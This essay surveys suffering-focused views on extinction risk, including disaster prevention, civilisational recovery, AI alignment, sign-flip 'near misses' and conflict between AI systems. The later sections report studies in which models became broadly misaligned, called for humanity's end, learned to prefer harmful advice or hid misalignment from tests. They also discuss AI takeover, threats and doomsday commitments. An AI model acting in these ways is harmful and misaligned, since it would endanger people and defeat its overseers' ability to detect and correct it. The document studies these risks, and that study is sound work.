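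### Principled reasons against causing extinction

Suffering-focused writers who think survival may increase suffering still give many reasons to reject any attempt to cause extinction. Some of these reasons are matters of principle and would apply even if the attempt were certain to succeed.

The most direct reason not to favour extinction is that a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill about 8 billion people. In his 2025 paper on suffering and extinction, Knutsson describes this as billions of personal disasters. He sees nothing bad in a lifeless planet, but the deaths and suffering leading to it could be terrible.

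People would also lose whatever they were living for, such as raising their children or finishing their work. Toby Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. These reasons don't depend on whether the far future will be good. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people, such as Michael St Jules, can still accept them.

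But 8 billion deaths may not be a decisive reason against causing extinction for someone who only adds up harms, because the suffering in a future that spans galaxies could be a vastly greater harm. The deaths make causing extinction wrong in every case only if killing people is wrong even when it would prevent greater harm. Many moral views include this rule, and a person can accept it while prioritising suffering in everything else.

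Consent matters for similar reasons. Knutsson argues that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to great harm without their consent and for others' benefit. He uses this argument against space colonisation, whose future victims can't consent. It applies at least as clearly to an attempt to cause extinction, which would kill people alive now for the sake of others. Voluntary extinction without suffering would be morally very different.

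Pettigrew raises a difficulty for this appeal to rights in an earlier draft. He writes that most people think even the right to decide whether to have a child can give way if using it would lead to immense misery for a large group. High enough stakes might therefore override other rights too. This is a serious problem for anyone who gives rights only limited weight, but less of a problem for someone who thinks the right not to be killed is absolute, or much stronger than the right to have a child.

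Pettigrew also doubts that people's wish for humanity to continue settles the matter, because they presumably want it to continue only if life is good on balance. But people with that conditional wish have not agreed to let someone else forecast the future and kill them if the forecast is bad.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Someone who is 90% confident that only suffering matters still thinks there is a 10% chance that extinction would destroy almost everything of value, and nobody could correct the mistake. This reason is principled too, but it weakens as a person becomes more confident in that view, and it depends on how they compare the stakes across moral theories.

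### Strategic reasons, and whether they are enough

Other reasons are strategic and depend on what an attempt to cause extinction would probably lead to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily, so an attempt would probably involve violence. If it failed, the survivors could inherit a poorer world with less international cooperation, and a long, miserable future could become more likely. Even a successful attempt might increase suffering if another species or AI took humanity's place.

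An attempt would also destroy trust. If people believed that the movement to reduce suffering might support mass killing, they would have good reason to oppose it, which would set back its other work. Knutsson (2019) mentions strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who have other values, and these apply to both traditional and negative utilitarians.

He also describes a more speculative argument based on approaches such as evidential decision theory. Deciding to override everyone else's wishes would suggest that similar agents elsewhere in the universe will do the same, perhaps for goals you oppose.

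Critics can accept all this and still think the strategic reasons are not enough, because those reasons cannot answer Smart's original case, in which the attempt is certain to succeed. There would be no long run, as Smart remarked, so nobody would be left to withdraw their trust. There would also be no danger of a failed catastrophe.

Some utilitarians reply that people do most good by developing a character that would never let them kill everyone. Knutsson agrees that this reply is unsatisfactory. The act could still be right according to the theory, and the best character for a president or dictator might be different. If people should ever calculate consequences, they should presumably do so when the stakes are this high.

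In practice, strategic reasons count heavily against any attempt to cause extinction, because nobody has the ruler's guarantee that it would be painless and completely successful. But anyone who thinks the ruler's act would be wicked even with that guarantee needs a different kind of explanation, which only a principle, such as a right not to be killed, can provide.

Deciding not to prioritise survival is much more ordinary than favouring extinction. A donor who funds pain relief instead of disaster shelters isn't trying to end humanity. In a draft paper on human extinction, Knutsson (2022) defends only moderate acts, such as spending less on colonising space and more on preventing severe suffering.

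## Does it matter which catastrophe is prevented?

A pandemic, a nuclear war and an AI takeover could each kill billions of people, but they would affect future suffering differently. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor points out that a pandemic or nuclear war would set technology back, perhaps permanently, while superintelligent AI would advance it and probably spread it into space.

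Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, who might rebuild and colonise space later. This weakens one possible reason for not preventing such disasters, the fear of space colonisation. The delay itself hardly matters. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions. Robin Hanson thinks people could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years of a collapse. Preventing a disaster can still change whether humanity ever expands into space and what kind of civilisation does so.

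### Delayed or prevented?

Gloor estimates that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe has an 80 to 93% chance of delaying space colonisation rather than preventing it. Most of his remaining doubt is about whether the disaster would kill everyone, not whether survivors could recover. He concludes that preventing all such disasters would make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely, but only in futures where one would otherwise have happened.

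Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 5%, and humanity is sure to expand if it doesn't happen. Preventing it then raises the chance of expansion by between 0.35 percentage points (7% of 5%) and 1 point (20% of 5%). In the remaining 4 to 4.65 points, humanity expands either way, but prevention means that today's civilisation does so instead of a rebuilt one.

The odds also depend on the disaster. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports median estimates from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks. The last column shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a billion deaths, which gives only a rough idea of how often disasters that severe would cause extinction.

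| Disaster | Over 1 billion deaths | Extinction | Extinction as a share of the worst disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

In 2013 Tomasik thought that even someone who cared only about suffering might want to prevent catastrophes, because they make war more likely and cooperation harder. In 2015 he added a note withdrawing his support for work on extinction risks other than AI, partly because he had come to think that some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, had a substantial chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of causing only chaos. That reason is weaker for nuclear war, and much weaker for natural pandemics.

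### Could survivors rebuild?

Civilisations arose independently in several parts of the world, and many rebuilt after collapsing. It is harder to tell whether industry would return, because trade already connected much of the world when the Industrial Revolution began, so later industrialisation elsewhere was not independent. Survivors of a collapse would have written records to learn from, but less coal, oil and metal ore would be easy to reach.

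In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead reports asking historians whether industrialisation was inevitable. David Christian thought its most general features were inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and that without this culture nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics. Past disasters cannot settle the question. The Black Death may have killed 17 to 45% of the world's people, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less.

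Beckstead guesses that full recovery is significantly more likely than not. *Update on civilizational collapse research* concludes that collapse would be temporary in most of the plausible scenarios it considers. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a society might lose essential capacities for centuries before recovering, and that recovery might not bring back today's institutions.

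A society that recovers might also collapse again. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, 200 times each. In their model, technology grows and resources shrink by fixed amounts each year. Society collapses when its resources run out or a random hazard strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant, usually for decades, and restarts with part of its original resources. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, and an authoritarian society short of resources collapsed almost ten times per run on average.

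Gloor, by contrast, thinks it would take an unlikely combination of factors to trap humanity in a loop of repeated collapse. His estimate depends heavily on the number of collapses. If each had a 7% chance of being final, humanity would have only a 48% chance of surviving ten. But the simulation is weak evidence that such a loop is likely. Blanco and colleagues chose most of the model's values to fit imagined scenarios, and technology in the model neither relieves shortages nor makes hazards rarer, so a society cannot use it to escape the loop. The model also cannot show how likely recovery is, because its equations restart every society that collapses.

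### Would a rebuilt civilisation cause more suffering?

Suppose expansion by today's civilisation would cause 100 units of suffering, and survivors of a disaster would have an 80% chance of rebuilding and expanding. The disaster leaves expected suffering unchanged if the rebuilt civilisation would cause 125 units, since 80% of 125 is 100. With a 93% chance, that figure falls to about 107.5. Someone who counted only future suffering should therefore want to prevent the disaster if a rebuilt civilisation would cause over 25% more suffering than today's in the first case, or over about 7.5% more in the second. This calculation leaves out the suffering in the disaster itself and the chance that another species or civilisation replaces humanity.

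One reason to expect a worse civilisation is that the present one may have been lucky. Beckstead lists democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, women's equality and low rates of violence among the gains of recent centuries. Nobody fully understands what caused them, so nobody can be confident they would return. He compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who knows little about trees and can't tell whether it would still grow tall after losing 40% of its branches. The argument is weaker for animals. Factory farming grew during the same period, so a new civilisation might not treat them any worse.

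Another reason is war. Tomasik notes that countries have built nuclear weapons because of international conflict, and fears that hostility and hardship after a catastrophe could lead to a similar race for advanced AI. He suggests that such a race could make the future 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than careful and cooperative development. If a race doubles future suffering, and a catastrophe raises the chance of a race from 40% to 60%, average suffering in an expanding civilisation rises by about 14%. That increase is enough to justify prevention if recovery is 93% likely, but not if it is 80% likely.

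There are also reasons to think a rebuilt civilisation would be no worse. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks rebuilding would recover most of Earth's altruistic potential. He expects civilisations to reach good values as long as they keep reflecting on them. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that survivors would have to learn to cooperate before they could colonise space, so those who succeeded might be more peaceful than people are now. Tomasik replied that they might instead keep order through authoritarian rule or through loyalty only to their own group.

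The effects of scarcer fuel are unclear too. Gloor expects a rebuilt society to be poorer at each level of technology, but it might have been civilised for longer by the time it caught up. That could make its values more sophisticated, or its people more conformist. Slower growth might spread power more evenly, which could make arms races either more or less likely.

Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, though he is not very confident. He tentatively concludes that preventing these disasters still increases the risk of astronomical suffering, because the benefits to values and stability do not make up for the greater chance of expansion. Given his own odds of recovery, he must expect the rebuilt civilisation to be less than about 25% worse on average, which is fairly optimistic if Tomasik's larger figures are plausible.

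Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on the damage to values and cooperation. They roughly calculate that preventing catastrophes humanity would survive has about half the long-term value of preventing extinction. They consider this benefit relevant even to strongly suffering-focused people. Upside-focused people usually face no trade-off, because prevention makes survival more likely and probably makes the future better if humanity survives.

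### Shelters and recovery aids

Shelters, food stores and archives of knowledge could help people to rebuild, but most would not prevent the disaster, so they are less attractive than prevention from a suffering-focused perspective. Suppose again that the disaster has a 5% chance of happening and that survivors have an 80% chance of rebuilding, which a shelter programme might raise to 90%. The table shows how much prevention and the shelter programme would each change expected suffering if expansion by today's civilisation would cause 100 units.

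| Suffering caused by the rebuilt civilisation | Preventing the disaster | Shelter programme |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today's | +1 | +0.5 |
| 20% more | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 50% more | −1 | +0.75 |

The worse the rebuilt civilisation would be, the stronger the case for prevention and the weaker the case for shelters. Tomasik also worries that shelters could make leaders less careful, because a disaster would seem less final. He would probably support recovery measures only in rare cases, such as when they also keep society stable during smaller disasters.

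Gloor would likewise judge a measure negative, by downside-focused standards, if it only made recovery more likely. But few measures have only that effect. For example, research into foods that people could produce after a catastrophe had ruined ordinary harvests might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and let people rebuild from a less desperate starting point. A reader of Gloor's essay replied that the research would mainly help by making collapse less likely, in which case it would work more like prevention.

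Blanco and colleagues recommend "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, and cite Norway's Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples, as an existing safeguard. In their simulations, the two factors that mattered most were how quickly society used up its resources and what share of resources it regained after a collapse. Upside-focused people have reason to support work on both. For people worried about expansion, using resources more slowly has the advantage that it could prevent a collapse instead of only helping afterwards.

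Prevention also has much broader moral support, because it saves the lives of people alive now. Measures that would only help their distant descendants rebuild appeal mainly to those who care about the long-term future. Suffering-focused people who want to cooperate with others therefore have a stronger reason to support prevention than to support such measures.

### Building trust along the way

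Measures against pandemics and nuclear war can also improve futures in which no disaster would have happened. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the broadest efforts promote peace and cooperation directly. Narrower efforts can help too. Agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons give governments practice working together, and monitoring for dangerous pathogens can make countries feel less threatened by biological attacks. Gloor adds that cooperation on other technologies might carry over to AI.

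Even a small improvement of this kind could outweigh the added risk from expansion. In the table's middle case, preventing the disaster adds 0.2 units to expected suffering. If the same work also built enough trust between countries to reduce suffering in all surviving futures by 0.2%, the two effects would cancel out. But nobody has measured how much trust such work creates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that targeted projects often look more promising for preventing extinction because fewer people work on them, but that these projects probably have smaller and less certain effects on peace.

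DiGiovanni warns against using these benefits to justify extinction work in general. The best way to prevent extinction isn't necessarily the best way to prevent smaller disasters, even if many projects do some of both. Many people who focus on the long-term future give pandemics and nuclear war lower priority because these disasters are unlikely to kill everyone. A donor who mainly wants to prevent damage to civilisation should therefore compare projects by how well they do that, and one who mainly wants more cooperation might do better to fund it directly. DiGiovanni still thinks that preventing the disasters most likely to undermine global cooperation is promising from a suffering-focused perspective.

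## Does aligning AI reduce both risks?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its designers intend. Some researchers use the word for the more ambitious aim of getting an AI to pursue what humanity values, or would value after long reflection. Many people focused on extinction risk and many focused on suffering risk see this work as an area of agreement. Unlike preventing a pandemic, alignment does little to make space colonisation more likely, because an AI that took over would probably colonise space anyway.

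### What an indifferent AI might do

A superintelligent AI whose goals have nothing to do with people or animals might kill everyone as a by-product of its industry. Sotala and Gloor describe two ways it could also create suffering. It might build vast numbers of software workers that can feel pain, or it might simulate people and evolution in such detail that the simulated creatures are conscious.

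Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be one of the simplest ways to do so. Happiness might be less useful to an AI that needed its workers only for fixed jobs. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage the play and exploration that build an individual's skills and friendships. Such an AI might therefore create workers that can feel fear but not joy.

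In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. An AI with this concern could run fewer or less detailed simulations and use slightly less efficient robots. If it also valued human lives, it would avoid both killing people and causing most of the suffering. Gloor thinks even a 5% chance that software can suffer would matter a great deal, given how many minds there might be.

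The amount of suffering an indifferent AI causes could depend on its goal. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, compares an AI that maximises the number of paperclips with one that only protects a single paperclip. Whenever the maximiser builds a computer for research, it uses resources that could have become paperclips. The protector has no other use for its resources, so it could spend nearly all of them on simulating possible threats. Gloor suspected that systems that learn from a reward signal might become like the protector, by seizing control of their own reward and guarding it. In that case, aligning them would prevent more suffering than aligning other kinds of AI. This is speculative, and he notes that an AI with such modest goals might also be easier to compromise with.

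### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that could produce a worse result than unrelated goals. Tomasik gives two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In SignFlip, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but a mistaken minus sign makes it minimise them, so it fills every galaxy it can reach with what people most want to avoid. In MisconfiguredMinds, an AI tries to create as many happy minds as possible but slightly misunderstands happiness, so it creates vast numbers of minds with something like severe depression. Tomasik hopes SignFlip is unrealistic. He considers MisconfiguredMinds perhaps slightly more realistic, and expects it to involve far less intense suffering because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

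People make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a hacker's email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". If he had replied with gibberish, it would have done no harm. DiGiovanni mentions a similar accident in AI from 2019, when OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce such text instead.

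Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. With no research, an AI's goals would probably be far from human values, so the risk would be close to zero. With perfect research, it would be zero. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows which.

Near misses are not obviously worse overall than other failures. A MisconfiguredMinds AI might share enough human values to avoid creating minds in the worst agony, whereas an AI that only maximized paperclips would have no reason to avoid simulating an animal being eaten alive. Many near misses might also create fewer conscious minds than a well-aligned AI would. Tomasik worries mostly about SignFlip and similar cases, which could be bad enough to matter even if they are very unlikely.

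Tomasik illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could possibly contain. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then prevent, at most, that millionth. If a sign error would make the AI produce the maximum possible suffering, any chance of that error above one in a million outweighs the benefit. Tomasik doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall, but he is less sure that people should try to build it explicitly into an AI.

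The danger also depends on which values the developers choose. An AI whose only goal was to reduce suffering would be as bad after a sign flip as one that also aimed to create happiness, since the worst outcome is the same for both. But MisconfiguredMinds could only come from an AI with the goal of creating many minds.

### How bad would a near miss have to be?

As an invented example, suppose alignment work lowers the chance that an indifferent AI kills everyone from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of a near miss from 0.1% to 0.3%. In all other futures alignment succeeds, so the chance of success rises from 79.9% to 89.7%. An indifferent AI would cause 100 units of suffering and an aligned one 10. The table shows how expected suffering depends on the severity of a near miss.

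| Suffering in a near miss | Without the work | With the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.1 | 19.3 | −8.8 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 22.0 | −7.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.0 | 49.0 | +11.0 |
| 1 million | 1,028 | 3,019 | +1,991 |

The work reduces expected suffering as long as a near miss would cause less than about 4,500 units of suffering, which is 45 times what an indifferent AI would cause. A future like MisconfiguredMinds might well fall below that threshold, but SignFlip would almost certainly be far above it.

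People who also value happiness can tolerate worse near misses. If an aligned future contains 1,000 units of happiness, alignment work adds 98 units of expected happiness. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should support the work unless a near miss would cause more than about 53,500 units of suffering. For someone who needs 100 units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, the threshold is 5,000 units of suffering, barely higher than if happiness didn't count.

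The result also depends on how much suffering an indifferent AI would cause. If it caused only 10 units, the same as in an aligned future, alignment work would increase expected suffering whenever a near miss caused more than 10 units. DiGiovanni's tentative guess that AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans gives people who put suffering first a reason to take this possibility seriously.

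In the example, the danger disappears if developers can cut the extinction risk without making near misses more likely. With near misses held at 0.1%, the same work prevents 9 units of expected suffering, however bad a near miss would be. This is why suffering-focused researchers care so much about how people do alignment work, not just how much they do.

### Faithful service to the wrong goals

An AI could also cause vast suffering by doing what its owners intend. Gloor imagines religious fundamentalists who use an aligned AI to punish people they regard as sinners. He also imagines developers who give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If 8 billion people shared the 10²² stars that a civilisation from Earth might affect, each would get over a trillion. If only one person in 10,000 used their share for cruelty, 800,000 shares would be used that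 way. An indifferent AI would have no reason to punish anyone, so better control over AI could make these outcomes more likely, especially if a few people had seized power.

Carelessness may be a more plausible danger than cruelty. Gloor worries that developers might lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out minds they would have come to care about after more thought, such as digital minds as simple as insects. An AI with random goals would neglect those minds too. But people like living things and stories about them, so an AI that served human tastes might create more of these neglected minds. It might simulate wild nature for its beauty, or fill virtual games with characters that can feel.

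Even an AI devoted to happiness might accept a lot of suffering if using workers that suffer let it expand faster and create more happy minds. Gloor suggests that if such an AI also compromised with people who prioritize reducing suffering, it could perhaps avoid most of this suffering while creating at most 15% fewer happy minds. That figure is only a guess, but if it is roughly right, modest concern for other people's values could prevent a lot of harm.

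Better engineering can't solve these problems, because the AI is working as intended. In 2016, Gloor proposed influencing the values themselves, by encouraging concern for unfamiliar kinds of minds and supporting the AI projects with the best values or the most cooperative approach. However, this could backfire in a near miss, because an AI meant to care about more kinds of minds could harm more kinds if its goals were reversed.

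### Designs that fail safely

Since avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than reaching a utopia, Gloor recommends "fail-safe" measures, which limit the suffering an AI causes if people lose control of it.

One such measure is a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. Sotala and Gloor add that reducing suffering could be a dangerous backup goal, because other AIs could then threaten to create suffering.

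In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes the more general principle that developers should keep their designs far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. An AI with a complete description of human values breaks this rule, because a single change is enough to reverse its goals.

Yudkowsky first considers, and rejects, a decoy. Developers could tell the AI that the worst possible outcome is for a certain meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If its goals were reversed, it would cover the universe in harmless paper. He thinks this would fail because a working AI would realise that the paper was a danger only because its own goals included avoiding it. It would then have a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

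His preferred solution is to build early systems without full human values. Developers would design an AI for limited tasks and have it avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If they trained it on labelled examples, they would label death and anything worse the same way, as "bad". An AI with its goals reversed might still be deadly, but those goals would not contain the information needed to pick out the outcomes people dread most.

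Yudkowsky thinks designers can more realistically keep an AI's design far from one that would create torment than from one that would kill everyone. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed, and that most simple goals would lead it to kill everyone, while far fewer would lead it to create torment.

Another remedy is to make AI systems corrigible, so that people can correct them or switch them off. Gloor points out that this would give people more time to notice a flaw before it became permanent. He also suggests starting with an AI that does little beyond making the world more stable and preventing arms races, so that people have longer to work out what they want. These measures would help against both extinction and near misses, but they would offer much less protection against cruel owners, who could correct the AI whenever it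 refused to be cruel.

### Can training distort a model's values?

Experiments with language models show that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. In the study that started this research, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes calling for the end of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seems to depend on what the training data implies about the writer's intentions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

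Models differ greatly in how easily this happens. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight publicly available models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and hostility to humans, and left out any questions on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

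The score measures how far a model moves from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible result (1). The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception increased in every model, though only by 0.005 in the Qwen model. Most models were already deceptive about half the time or more on these tests. For example, a deception score of 0.425 would mean a rise from 60% to 77%.

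The two newest models were the least affected, but for the Qwen model this may be because the training method left most of its unusual architecture untouched. The Ministral model also became less capable, so part of its high score may reflect mistakes rather than worse values. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on other language models to grade the answers.

Puri and Prakash's *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) comes closest to testing a sign flip. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns which ones people prefer. One of these reward models initially never preferred harmful advice to sound advice in 799 test pairs. Puri and Prakash then trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer labelled as better. It went on to prefer harmful advice in 86% of pairs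 from seven other fields after the medical training, and in 97% after the financial training.

A control version, trained to prefer politer medical advice, chose harmful answers in fewer than 10% of pairs. The harmful training had a weaker effect on broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The retrained reward models preferred the harmful answers to these questions 17% and 37% of the time. Ordinary language models trained on the same data changed less than the reward models. One preferred harmful advice in 25% of pairs before the training and in 54% to 71% afterward, depending on the data and the training method.

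Developers might easily miss the reversal, because the retrained reward models lost only about 5 points out of 100 on a standard benchmark and 7 to 11 points on its safety section. If developers used such a model to train other systems, it could pass on its reversed preferences while still seeming to work well.

These results make it more plausible that a small error could reverse an AI's values across many subjects. But preferring bad advice is very different from trying to create as much suffering as possible. Before training, the reward model scored sound advice about 37 points higher than harmful advice on average. Afterwards, it scored harmful advice about 3 points higher, whereas an exact sign flip would have put harmful advice 37 points ahead. Training on politeness shrank the gap just as much without reversing it, so the small gap may be a side effect of the training method. Either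 way, the experiment shows only that the model's ranking of ordinary answers reversed, not which outcome it would rank highest among all possible outcomes.

The experiments also don't show how often near misses would happen by accident, since the researchers chose bad training data on purpose. Accidents do seem possible, since *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for reward in a real company's training process. But nobody can use these studies to estimate figures like the 0.1% and 0.3% in the invented example.

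#### Villains in the training data

Research into the causes of broad misalignment raises a problem for Yudkowsky's principle. The Persona Subspace study found a pattern of activity that seems to represent a misaligned character and was present before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not received the harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

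In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four models by strengthening or weakening single features of the models' internal activity. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Yudkowsky wanted early systems to lack the information needed to identify the worst outcomes. Language models learn from human writing, which describes cruelty in detail, so they already have much of that information. Having it doesn't make a model cruel, but these experiments suggest that small changes can make a model act more like the villains in its training data. Developers of language models may have to rely more on detecting and correcting such changes than on keeping the information out.

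OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of further training on harmless data could reverse the misalignment. One internal feature, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", sometimes revealed the problem before ordinary tests did. However, *Knowingly Wrong* describes a 2026 study in which further training on harmless data only hid the misalignment. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. A developer could therefore wrongly think that a near miss had been fixed.

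### Is alignment work good overall?

In a 2018 essay, Gloor concludes that, for people who put suffering first, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if researchers take strong precautions against them. He expects many researchers to take such precautions anyway, since several layers of protection make sense when a problem is unfamiliar and complex. But he thinks the priorities of suffering-focused and upside-focused people could diverge if researchers believed they had very little time. Most upside-focused people have an easier decision, because alignment both prevents extinction and makes an excellent future possible.

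DiGiovanni is less optimistic. He thinks alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI, and that work on it is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing them. An aligned AI might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering, malicious people might use it, and partial success at alignment might lead to a near miss. Preventing the worst outcomes might require only limited control over an AI's preferences, which could be easier to achieve than full alignment.

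The disagreement is partly about what counts as alignment work. Gloor strongly favors only work that guards against the worst failures, while DiGiovanni assesses efforts to make AI more aligned in general. Tomasik likewise thinks people worried about near misses can probably do more good by promoting research on how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research. DiGiovanni sees a more robust option in research that helps AI systems with different goals avoid destructive conflict.

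## How could conflict between AI systems cause both extinction and suffering?

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended, the systems could fight because their owners might want different things. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), treats destructive conflict and coercion between powerful AI systems as dangers in their own right. Much of the theory comes from political scientists who study war.

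### Why capable agents might fight

War is puzzling because both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever the result, both would have been better off agreeing to it without a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops rational leaders from finding such a deal.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a prize worth 100, such as a group of data centres. They can split it or fight for all of it, but each loses 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. With even odds, a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side, so neither does worse by accepting a split that gives it at least 30. More generally, if A's chance of winning is p and the two sides' losses from fighting are c(A) and c(B), as fractions of the prize, both prefer a deal in which A's share is between p − c(A) and p + c(B). Such deals exist whenever fighting causes losses, as long as the sides agree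 on the odds, can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling.

Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the prize, such as a throne, seems impossible to divide. Rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon finds private information and the inability to make credible promises more convincing as explanations.

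#### Private information

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80%, and B puts its own at 70%. A expects 80 − 20 = 60 from a fight, and B expects 70 − 20 = 50. Together they demand at least 110 out of 100, so no deal can satisfy both.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 30 | Yes, with 40 to spare |
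| 70% | 60% | 50 | 40 | Yes, with 10 to spare |
| 80% | 70% | 60 | 50 | No, they are 10 short |

The two estimates can add up to 140% before a deal becomes impossible. If each side lost only 5 by fighting, the limit would be 110%, so smaller losses from war leave less room for error in the estimates.

At least one side must be wrong, and both would gain from comparing their evidence. According to Fearon, they don't because each has a reason to bluff. A side that seems strong gets a better deal, so neither can take the other's word. A side can also lose an advantage by proving it has one. If A shows B a flaw it has found in B's defences, B can fix it.

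AI systems might overcome this better than governments do. Clifton suggests that two rivals could consult a war simulator they both trust, or let it decide who gets the prize. But they would first have to give the simulator accurate information about their strengths.

#### Promises nobody can enforce

Rivals who agree on all the facts may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but next year A will have a 90% chance of winning. A fight next year would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to B, so B would have to accept whatever A offered, even nothing. A could promise today to leave B 40 permanently and keep 60, which both prefer to the 30 each can expect from fighting now. But if nothing will hold A to that promise next year, B does better to attack today.

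Fearon traces preventive war to a rising power's inability to credibly promise that it won't use its future strength against a rival. This problem could be severe among AI systems if a new model or a larger data centre can change the balance of power within months. A single world authority could enforce such a promise, but it would bring dangers of its own.

AI systems might also be able to make binding commitments. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni mentions AI systems that hand decisions to subordinate agents whose fixed instructions others can inspect. Each system could then adopt a rule such as "cooperate if and only if the other side has adopted this same rule". If A could commit in this way to leaving B 40, B would have no reason to attack.

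#### Commitments that clash

Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. If both do it at once, they crash. Researchers call this kind of competition a commitment race.

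DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the clash. They could avoid this by promising to back down if their demands are incompatible. But a rival that knew this could demand more, so each may prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

Greater transparency could make such races better or worse. Clifton notes that a closely watched country would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret. But transparency could also encourage drastic commitments, since throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken helps only if the other driver sees it happen.

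### From a failed deal to extinction or suffering

The figure of 20 in the example includes only the two fighters' own losses. If their war would also kill every human, neither would count those deaths as a loss unless it cared about people or needed them. Two AI systems could therefore find a war acceptable even if it would cause human extinction.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful new AI. One demands a 50% share of those values. The other demands 80% and has committed to setting off a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. If it kills everyone, the failed negotiation has caused human extinction.

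The same negotiation could lead to an s-risk if the second agent had threatened to create vast numbers of suffering minds. Whether or not humanity survived, the agent that carried out the threat would still exist and could have the resources of many stars. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks threats against altruistic values, by powerful AI systems or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

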